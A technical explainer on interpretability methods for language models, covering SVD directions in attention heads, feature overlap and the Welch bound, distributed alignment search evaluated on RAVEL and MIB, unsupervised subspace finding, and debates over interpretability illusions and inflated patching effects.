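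Another difficulty arises when two singular values are equal or nearly equal. The matrix with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3) has two singular values of 5. It sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to perpendicular vectors of length 5, and does the same to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Any perpendicular pair of unit vectors is a correct set of reading directions for this matrix, and nothing in the matrix identifies which pair, if any, matches concepts.

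In practice, singular values are rarely exactly equal, so SVD gives definite directions, but when two values are close, a small change in the weights can alter their directions a lot. In head 9.7, the direction that promotes "they" and "their" has a singular value of 9.23, and the one that promotes "he" and "his" has 8.87. A change to the matrix of size 0.18, about 2% of either value, can rotate both directions by 22.5 degrees and mix the two sets of words. The words are recognisable in the trained model, so the directions may well be meaningful in this case, but SVD doesn't guarantee that. Ahmad and colleagues don't include near-equal singular values in their list of limitations.

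Finally, a direction that is enough for one task may have other roles. Ahmad and colleagues trained each set of masks on a single task, so the masks can't reveal those roles. They acknowledge that the directions they find depend heavily on the dataset. For example, the "her" direction in head 11.7 is useless for choosing between "he" and "she", but it may be useful in other texts.

Merullo and colleagues found a case where the same directions do serve other tasks. On the Mary-and-John sentences, a head's direction carried a position rather than the repeated name. When they replaced the head's output with a multiple of that direction, they could block either the first or the second name, whatever the names were.

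They then gave the model a list of objects, followed by the same list with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. They raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86% by setting three of these directions according to the position of the correct answer. On ordinary text, the heads were active mainly in lists and in other places where the model should avoid repetition. Deleting these directions to stop the model from tracking names would probably damage its handling of lists too.

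A mask can keep or remove only the directions that SVD supplies. If a concept lies halfway between two of them, the mask has to keep both, along with anything else they encode. Ahmad and colleagues suggest letting the directions change during training. Methods that train a subspace for a chosen concept adjust its directions without starting from SVD. The rank-one pieces in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* are learned from the weights and need not be perpendicular.

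## Can a subspace be found that holds one concept and leaves the others alone?

Researchers can also train a subspace, at any angle in activation space, to isolate a concept. When a component has more features than dimensions, geometry limits how well this can work, though less than it may seem. In experiments, intervening on trained subspaces has changed a model's representation of one property of a city while leaving most of the city's other properties alone. Nearly all of these experiments concern the residual stream, not the output of a single head or MLP block.

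### How much does overlap cost?

Take two features with unit directions a and b whose dot product is 0.3. An activation with an amount α of the first and β of the second is αa + βb, and its dot product with b is β + 0.3α. Projecting out a leaves β(b − 0.3a), whose dot product with b is

β(1 − 0.3²) = 0.91β

Erasing a therefore reduces b's contribution to what later layers can read along b from 1 to 0.91, however much of a the activation contained. It also removes 0.3α, the false signal that a added to that reading. With an overlap of 0.1, b's contribution would fall by 1%, and with an overlap of 0.7, it would fall by about half.

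A model that stores more features than it has dimensions can't avoid overlaps. For m unit directions in d dimensions, with m larger than d, the average squared dot product over all pairs is at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

This is the Welch bound, which can be derived by writing the dot products of all the directions in an m-by-m table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are above zero. The squared entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at m²/d, when d eigenvalues all equal m/d. Subtracting the m diagonal entries and dividing by the m(m − 1) remaining ones gives the bound.

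For 1,000 features in a 64-dimensional head, the mean squared overlap between features is at least 936/63,936, or about 0.0146, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.12. Erasing one feature's direction therefore removes at least 1.5% of the other features' squared length on average. Adding more features hardly changes this, because the lower bound never exceeds 1/d, which is about 0.0156 for d = 64.

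The bound rules out a head that keeps all 1,000 features separate, but a head could still isolate one feature perfectly by keeping it perpendicular to the other 999, which would then share 63 dimensions. The minimum root-mean-square overlap would be 0.122 among those 999, compared with 0.121 among all 1,000. The bound also limits only an average, so two particular features can be perpendicular or nearly parallel.

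Small overlaps add up when a researcher removes many directions. Deleting a random eight-dimensional subspace from a 64-dimensional head removes, on average, one eighth of each feature's squared length. Overlaps also add up when many features are active together. If 20 features are active at strength 1 with random signs, and the mean squared overlap between two features is 0.0146, the other 19 add an error of about √(19 × 0.0146) = 0.53 to the reading of any one of them. With only two active, the error is about 0.12. A model can therefore tolerate much larger overlaps between features that rarely occur together.

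Rare co-occurrence of concepts a and b helps only if the researcher erases a just in the texts where it occurs. If a and b never occur in the same text, this leaves b unharmed. Erasing a from every text weakens b wherever b occurs, even in texts without a.

### Concepts that exclude one another

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that many features come in mutually exclusive groups. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, for example, it can't be Bob. Because at most one feature in such a group is active at a time, the features can share a few dimensions with little interference. Features from different groups do occur together, so keeping the groups perpendicular reduces interference between them.

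To test this, they trained the toy model of superposition on 40 features in two groups of 20, with 12 dimensions to store them. On each input, each group had a 75% chance of containing one active feature and otherwise had none. After training, features in the same group overlapped, features in different groups were perpendicular, and each group took up five dimensions.

This arrangement need not increase the total overlap. By the Welch bound, 40 directions in 12 dimensions have an average squared overlap of at least 0.060. If each group gets six separate dimensions, the minimum average is 0.123 within a group and zero between groups, which is again 0.060 over all pairs. Only features that never occur together then overlap.

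If real models do the same, a subspace can isolate some concepts better than others. Suppose a model stores the continents as one group. A researcher could remove "continent" and leave "language" intact, but removing only "Asia" would also remove part of "Europe".

The separation in the toy model depended on how often the groups were active and how many dimensions were available. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, features from different groups began to overlap. With four groups and only ten dimensions, the two larger groups, whose individual features were rarer, shared dimensions.

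### Training a subspace by swapping

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a subspace through its effect on the model's output. Suppose researchers think that the activation at the last token of a city's name has a subspace for the continent. They then proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", and on a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activations h and h′.
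2. They rotate both activations with an orthogonal matrix Q, which starts out random. The new coordinates are Qᵀh and Qᵀh′.
3. They replace the first k coordinates of the Paris activation with those of the Tokyo activation, rotate the result back and let the model finish the base prompt.
4. They compute the loss, −log p("Asia"), and adjust Q to reduce it, keeping the model's own weights fixed.

They repeat this for many pairs of cities. The first k columns of Q then span the subspace for continents. If P is the matrix of these columns, the swap replaces h with h − PPᵀh + PPᵀh′, which is an ordinary interchange intervention on a subspace.

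For a two-dimensional example, let the columns of Q be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and let k be 1. If the Paris activation is (2, 1) and the Tokyo activation is (−1, 2), their rotated coordinates are (2, 1) and (1, −2). Replacing Paris's first rotated coordinate with Tokyo's gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (1.4, 0.2).

Linear erasure finds a subspace with a probe instead. Researchers train a linear probe θ to predict the continent from what remains after the projection, and at the same time adjust P to make the probe fail:

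min over θ, max over P of CE(θᵀ(h − PPᵀh), continent)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. If the best linear probe fails, no linear readout can recover the continent. But training never uses the language model's output, so the subspace may contain information that a probe can decode but that doesn't affect the output.

The basic form of DAS has a different weakness, because its loss rewards any swap that produces "Asia" and doesn't penalize changes to the model's other answers about Paris. A subspace that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would achieve a perfect loss.

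### Testing isolation with RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* dataset to test whether swapping the contents of a subspace changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city, for example, has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The researchers tested Llama2-7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, mainly on prompts that it answers correctly. They made all the swaps in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, trying every layer, and reported city scores from layer 16 and all other scores from layer 7.

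For an attribute A, the scores are

Cause = share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value of A

Iso = share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value of another attribute, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

If swapping the continent subspace from Tokyo into Paris makes the model put Paris in "Asia", this counts towards Cause. If the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French", this counts towards Iso. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 100, so its Disentangle score is about 50.

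Huang and colleagues compared DAS and linear erasure with PCA directions, SAE features and a learned mask that selects individual coordinates of the stream. They also introduced multi-task versions of the mask and of DAS, which train for both scores at once. The loss for multi-task DAS is

CE(answer about A after the swap, source's value) + average over other attributes A* of CE(answer about A* after the swap, base's value)

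The table gives Disentangle scores averaged over the five entity types. The researchers tested each method on entities and on prompt templates that were not in its training data.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA directions | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear erasure | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coordinate mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
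| Multi-task coordinate mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Most of these results are poor, given that leaving the model alone scores 50 points. SAE features and linear erasure did no better than that, or barely better. The SAE was small by current standards, with 16,384 features and 100,000 training sentences for each type of entity, so its score is weak evidence about larger ones. The linear erasure result is further evidence that decodable information may have little effect. For new cities, a linear probe at layer 7 predicted the continent with 96% accuracy, but swapping the subspace that erasure found at layer 16 changed the continent only 21% of the time.

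On new entities, multi-task training improved DAS most for cities. These are the scores for new cities:

| Attribute | DAS, Cause | DAS, Iso | Multi-task DAS, Cause | Multi-task DAS, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
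| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

Swapping a subspace that DAS trained for the country usually changed other attributes as well. The multi-task version isolated attributes much better, raising the average Iso from 51.3 to 89.8. Part of this gain came from changing the intended attribute less often, as the average Cause fell from 73.0 to 57.1. For new entities of the other four types, its average Cause was only between 8.8 and 34.0. Results also depended on the wording of the question. With new prompts about familiar cities, swapping the language subspace changed the language just 20% of the time.

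The subspaces were also large. Multi-task DAS could do well with about 4% of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, but for most attributes the researchers got better scores with 512 or 2,048. A subspace that takes up half the stream may contain a lot that questions about six attributes can't reveal.

### Attributes that would not separate

Country and language were hard to separate with all five methods that used labels, including multi-task DAS, and so were latitude and longitude. But language and continent could be separated. The average Iso can hide a pair that is hard to separate. If a country subspace always changed the language but never the other four attributes, its Iso would still be 80.

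The clearest failure was on verbs. For the past tense of new verbs, DAS scored 92.0 on Cause and 11.9 on Iso, so the swap seems to have replaced the whole verb. Multi-task DAS scored 88.4 on Iso but 1.2 on Cause, which is almost the same as doing nothing. This makes sense if the model stores which verb it is and derives both "wrote" and "writes" from that, because the past tense would then have no separate subspace at this point in the model.

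The model may work out a city's language from its country. If so, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese, and a method that reports this side effect has described the model correctly. Huang and colleagues treat inseparable attributes as possible evidence of how the model organises its knowledge. The agreement between five methods supports this explanation, but all five look for linear subspaces, so they could all miss the same non-linear separation.

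The results also depend on the layer. For the country subspace that multi-task DAS found, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Subspaces from the earliest layers did not work for new cities at all.

### Results since 2025

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL's country, continent and language questions in a benchmark for newer models. They use a single accuracy score. Half the questions ask about the attribute whose subspace they swapped, so the answer should change. The other half ask about another attribute, so the answer should stay the same. DAS trains on this score in *MIB*, so it is similar to the multi-task version of DAS.

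*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) adds scores for random subspaces, which show how much accuracy is possible without training the subspace. It also tests the paper's own method, PSI, which trains a subspace by swapping but takes the target answers from the model instead of a list of correct answers. The table gives the accuracy in percent at each method's best layer in the residual stream.

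| Method | Gemma 2 2B: continent | country | language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Coordinate mask | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| PSI | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

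Random subspaces probably score above 50 on continents because many pairs of cities are on the same continent, so the right answer often doesn't change. DAS beats them by 13 to 23 points and has the highest score in every column. It isolates continents fairly well, with scores of 83% to 85%, but not countries, where it scores 64% to 67%. Although the SAE features came from large public SAEs, they were no better overall than the stream's own coordinates.

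*SAEBench* (2025) uses RAVEL to compare SAEs. Its test trains a mask that moves some of Tokyo's feature values to Paris, then checks, for example, that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applied multi-task DAS to the language attribute in Llama 3.1 8B and chose layer 14, again near the middle of the model.

Some newer methods drop the assumption that one linear subspace fits every input. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team used low-dimensional and non-linear projections to make significant gains on the part of *MIB* that covers concepts. A more flexible map can make a swap succeed, but we may learn less about the model from that success. Muratore and Mathis restrict their method to linear maps for this reason.

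Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the residual stream's activations into up to 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten-dimensional subspace. Some regions covered a broad topic such as films, and others a single token such as "National". The method learns the regions without labels, yet it beat the coordinate mask on five of eight *MIB* tasks and was often competitive with DAS. A broad concept such as emotion was spread over several neighbouring regions, so a single subspace across the whole activation space may not represent it well.

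### Finding subspaces without labels

DAS requires a concept to be chosen in advance. Huang and Hahn's neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) instead uses only activations to divide the whole residual stream into perpendicular subspaces.

The method builds on the idea of mutually exclusive groups of features. Imagine a three-dimensional space with a group of three features in the horizontal plane and a group of two along the vertical axis. Every activation is the sum of one feature from each group. Projecting the activations onto the horizontal plane puts them on just three lines, so each has a close neighbour. Projecting them onto a vertical plane, which mixes the groups, spreads them over the whole plane, so neighbours are further apart. The correct division is therefore the one with the smallest distances between neighbours.

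NDM learns a rotation R and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. For each activation hₙ and each block s, it finds the nearest other activation within that block, and it adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ distance(block s of Rhₙ, block s of its nearest neighbour)

The blocks start with 32 dimensions each. During training, the method estimates how much information each pair of blocks shares and merges pairs that share too much. In the toy model with 40 features, it recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

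Huang and Hahn then tested NDM on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information that earlier circuit studies had located in the residual stream. These included the previous token, the repeated name in the Mary-and-John task and the starting year in the greater-than task. For each one, they swapped every subspace in turn and measured the effect on the answer. They summarised the S effects e₁ to e_S with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

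G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ eᵢ)

With four subspaces, G is 0 if all have the same effect, 0.5 if two share the whole effect equally, and 0.75 if one has the whole effect. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of subspaces grows. They also calculated G after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance, so that a large subspace would not have the largest effect merely because it contains everything.

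The average was 0.71 for NDM, 0.56 for the best baseline (subspaces built from clusters of SAE features) and 0.21 for a random rotation. Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. In the greater-than task, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, and none of the other 12 lowered it by more than 5.4 points. The repeated name was less concentrated, and before any adjustment for size, NDM scored 0.50 on it, compared with 0.74 for the SAE clusters.

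The researchers chose the best of 24 training settings using these same tests, which makes 0.71 somewhat optimistic. But 22 of the 24 settings scored above 0.56, so the choice of setting doesn't explain the advantage over the baseline.

A high Gini coefficient shows that most of a concept's effect comes from one subspace, but that subspace may also hold other concepts. To check, Huang and Hahn looked for inputs that produce nearly the same activation within a subspace. In layer 4, one subspace consistently encoded the current token, and others encoded the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Elsewhere, the meaning of a subspace sometimes changed with the context, and some small subspaces had no clear meaning.

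The most direct evidence of isolation comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Huang and Hahn gave it prompts that say Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for the field of his prize. The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics", and on prompts like this it copied about 60% of the time. They then took activations from a prompt with an invented name, which gave the model nothing to recall. When they inserted only a 256-dimensional part of these activations, the model always copied. When they took the same part from a prompt that disrupts copying, the rate of recalled answers did not change. A second subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected copying but not recall. So the two processes pass at least partly through separate subspaces, though nobody has worked out the full circuits.

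### Subspaces inside attention heads

Results for the residual stream don't carry over directly to a single component. Researchers can remove a subspace found in the stream from one head's output, but DAS and NDM fit their subspaces to the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. In Llama2-7B, a head can write in at most 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 512 or 2,048 of the best subspaces in RAVEL. RAVEL does not test how removing such a subspace from one head's output affects the head's other functions.

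*MIB* has one test inside attention heads, using the four in GPT-2 Small that stop the name movers from copying the repeated name. Their outputs carry two signals about that name, its position in the sentence and its identity. Mueller and colleagues predicted how much the model should prefer the correct name when only one signal changes, and measured the squared error of the prediction after each swap. When they swapped whole heads, swapping three best matched the prediction for position, and swapping one best matched the prediction for identity. They then trained subspaces within the outputs of these heads.

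| What the researchers swapped | Error, position | Error, identity | Accuracy, position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.19 | 5.39 | 33.3% |
| Random subspace | 5.87 | 3.69 | 40.5% |
| Whole head outputs | 2.45 | 2.82 | 77.2% |
| DAS subspace, as published in *MIB* | 2.20 | 2.08 | not given |
| DAS subspace, repeated by Muratore and Mathis | 2.27 | 2.93 | 79.0% |

Choosing the right three heads gave nearly all of the accuracy for the position, and training a subspace added less than two percentage points. *MIB* reported a clear advantage for the subspace on the identity, but Muratore and Mathis could not reproduce it. Their subspace did slightly worse than swapping the whole head.

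This is weak support for subspaces within heads. It comes from one small model and from heads that already divide the two signals between them fairly well, so a subspace has little to improve. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 would be a harder and more informative test, because it handles newlines, years and split words with the same weights.

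## If changing a subspace changes the output, does the subspace hold the concept?

Changing a subspace can change the output even if the subspace doesn't hold the concept. Patching along a direction changes the output if the direction varies with the concept and later layers respond to changes along it. A mix of two unrelated directions can meet both conditions even if each direction alone meets only one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find such mixtures because it trains a subspace only on the output after patching.

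### A patch that works through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a network of three hidden neurons. From an input number x, the network computes

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

so its output always equals its input. Neuron 3 carries the number. Neuron 1 also varies with the input, but it is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is dormant. It is zero for every input, but the output would change if something activated it.

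Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which matches the source. Swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between neurons 1 and 2, gives the same output. The states differ by (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with v is 4/√2, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap gives the source's output for any two inputs, although it doesn't change neuron 3. Instead, it uses the difference in neuron 1 to set neuron 2 to a value that no input produces.

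Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and name mover heads in later layers read it. The layer 8 MLP block lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. The researchers trained one DAS direction on the block's 3,072 neuron activations and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped each direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the aim of the swap.

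| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that W_out reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

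W_out reduces the block's 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. Much of the MLP direction lay in these dimensions, and removing that part reduced the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the name movers don't read, and they consider this direction faithful to the model's computation.

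Researchers can also use these comparisons as checks. They can swap only the part of a direction that later weights act on, test whether that part by itself varies with the concept, and swap the whole component. Makelov and colleagues also recommend looking for evidence beyond the final output and searching in the residual stream, because information can bypass an MLP block.

The researchers expect the illusion in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block's neurons read from the stream, so their activations vary with the signal, and W_out can write in almost any direction. Both conditions for the illusion are therefore met whatever the block does. When they used an MLP with random weights instead, they found a direction with an even larger effect.

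The illusion may also explain why the layer where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. Makelov and colleagues found that a standard way of editing a fact in the MLP weights is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention hardly changed the fact. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

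### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, consider these results ordinary for distributed representations. A model's activations normally vary in some directions that later weights ignore, and there is no reason to expect a real representation to exclude those directions. A faithful direction can therefore lose much of its effect when researchers remove its disconnected part.

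For example, neuron 3 of the three-neuron network carries the number but fails the test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with only the second vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the intended change.

The same calculation for the illusory direction leaves two fifths of the change, so the wrong direction does better on the test. But if we rescale the shortened vectors to length one, as a swap along a direction normally requires, both directions keep their full effect. Either way, the test can't identify the faithful direction in this network.

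Which direction is faithful may also depend on how we describe the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden coordinates gives an equivalent network in which the illusory direction plays the role of neuron 3. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways. On this view, a swap along one direction reveals a pathway whose effect another pathway normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues doubt that real models contain such well-matched pairs of pathways in every MLP block between two communicating components, and the result with random weights supports their doubt.

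Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers in a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large change in logit difference may also mean little. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, the logit difference halves, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component can matter even if changing it alone doesn't change the answer.

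The objection is stronger for another experiment, which changed the facts the model states, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only force one answer. The experiment with names avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

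Neither group in the dispute thinks the MLP block normally does much to pass on the name's position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a direction in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP. The figure was 48% for the combined attention output of layer 8 and 0% for each head alone. The two most important heads together stayed below 20%. The position may therefore be spread over many heads, although counting changed answers would also miss a head that supplies a small part of the signal.

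### How a part can have more effect than the whole

Patching the DAS direction in the residual stream changed the logit difference more than patching the whole stream did, even though the whole stream contains that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this happens. It uses whole-state patching as a reference, which copies the entire state at one place from the source run. This involves no training, so it measures how much of the difference between the two inputs the model itself passes on through that place.

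Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state, where the output is the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. To first order, meaning that the output responds linearly to small changes, the effects are

swapping along a unit direction d: (w · d)(d · Δ)

swapping the whole state: w · Δ

If d₁, d₂, … are perpendicular unit directions that span the space, then

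w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + …

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

In two dimensions, let the concept change the state by Δ = (1, 0), and let w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping only along Δ. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), has a larger effect of 1.31 × 0.92 = 1.21. Swapping along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.21, so the two effects sum to 1. The halfway swap isolates the concept less well than the swap along Δ because it moves the state by (0.85, 0.35), which changes the second coordinate, and the concept never does.

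Now let w = (0, 1). The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Swapping the whole state does nothing, but swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, so inflated effects and the illusion have the same geometry. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest possible effect of one direction, divided by the effect of the whole state, is

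½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 1.21 at 45 degrees, and grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees.

### The loss determines the size of the effect

Standard DAS minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source answer becomes more likely, even after swapping the subspace has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the consequences of this at the last layer's output at the final position. Only normalisation and the unembedding follow, so swapping the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call this the total effect.

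Across 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, DAS trained with cross-entropy produced an effect larger than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the loss, to a squared error that penalises any departure from the total effect, DAS typically produced an effect within 3% of the total effect.

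On new RAVEL prompts, DAS still exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. A direction that changes the output too much can do so for every city, so testing on new inputs may not remove the excess.

Earlier in the network, the effect of swapping the whole state varies from place to place, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it separately at 18,221 sites in six models of up to about one billion parameters. A site is the residual stream at one layer and one part of the sentence. At 16,489 sites, swapping only the subspace found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state, with a median excess of 14% of the total effect. At 8,800 of these sites, swapping the subspace also improved accuracy, the measure used in RAVEL and most of *MIB*, by producing the source answer significantly more often.

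Training a direction with a squared error against the total effect still gave results that were too large at these sites, because a single site normally passes on only part of that effect. Changing the target to the effect of the whole state at the same site removed most of the excess. A direction trained this way cannot provide independent evidence of how much the site contributes, because the researchers must measure that before training.

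The excess does not require training. Over sites outside the Mary-and-John task, the average difference between the states for two classes of input, such as singular and plural subjects, had a summed effect 0.88 times that of the whole state. The figure was 0.93 for the average gradient and 2.11 for the direction halfway between the two, as expected from the geometry.

Much of the excess depends on changes in later attention patterns. Holding all of those patterns at their values from the base run removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to classify a film review containing "I cherished it". Patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced about a tenth of the total effect. Patching only the DAS direction there produced 86%, which fell to 9% when the attention patterns were held fixed.

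A trained direction can redirect attention for the same geometric reason it can inflate an effect. A head's attention to a word depends on the dot product between the word's state and some vector a. If a is perpendicular to Δ, the difference between the two states, swapping the whole state leaves that attention unchanged, but swapping along a direction between a and Δ increases it. The final position then receives information from a word that would otherwise contribute little to it.

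DAS's high scores on CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, do not show that it finds the concept more precisely than whole-state patching does. DAS typically scores two to three times as high, but when Tanyel and Ayvaz subtracted each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS came out ahead in only two of nine model sizes.

### What the route test can decide

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a route test to show whether a learned effect occurs where the model itself passes the concept on:

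1. Measure the effect of swapping the whole state at the site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Keep whichever gives the site the larger contribution. This matters when two words jointly carry a concept.
2. If this contribution is clearly above zero, divide the effect of the learned direction by it. A ratio clearly above 1 means that the learned effect is inflated.
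3. If the contribution is not clearly above zero, but the learned effect is clearly above both zero and the contribution, call the site off-route. Do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

The researchers also repeat the learned swap with attention fixed. In the film review, the word "sweet" in layer 8 passes the test, with 53% of the total effect for DAS and 54% for the whole state. The verb in layer 10 has a ratio of 8.5. In all, they find 4,300 off-route sites, but most effects there are small, with a median of 4% of the total.

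The test does not settle the dispute over illusions. An off-route effect could come from a pathway that the patch creates or from two existing pathways that cancel each other out, and the whole state has no net effect in either case. The test can also miss a concept that three or more parts of a sentence carry together.

Passing the test also does not show that a direction belongs to the concept. In the three-neuron network, swapping the whole state from 5 into 1 gives 5, and so does swapping only the illusory direction, so the illusory direction has a ratio of 1 and passes. The test does not measure what else changes, either. Copying the whole state from Tokyo to Paris transfers the continent along with the language and everything else the state contains.

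All 18,221 sites are in the residual stream, so the counts don't measure how often DAS inflates effects within a head. The same comparison works equally well within heads. In the *MIB* test inside GPT-2's attention heads, the trained subspace did only slightly better than swapping the whole heads, so there was little excess effect to explain.

### States the model never produces

Swapping part of one normal state into another can create a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. For almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates being swapped, some swaps will leave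 the normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured such departures in practice for DAS, SAE reconstructions and patching along the difference between two averages.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the unusual part of the state has no effect on later layers, it can't affect conclusions about the output. If it activates a pathway that normal inputs leave inactive, a correct answer may not be evidence of how the model normally produces that answer. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a loss that keeps patched states close to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this didn't make the swaps less accurate. But the loss penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues present it only as a first step.

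Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out whether harmful departures can be detected. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to patched states. The researchers switched them off to see which successful swaps depended on them. When they trained DAS with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes on a pronoun task came mainly through these pathways.

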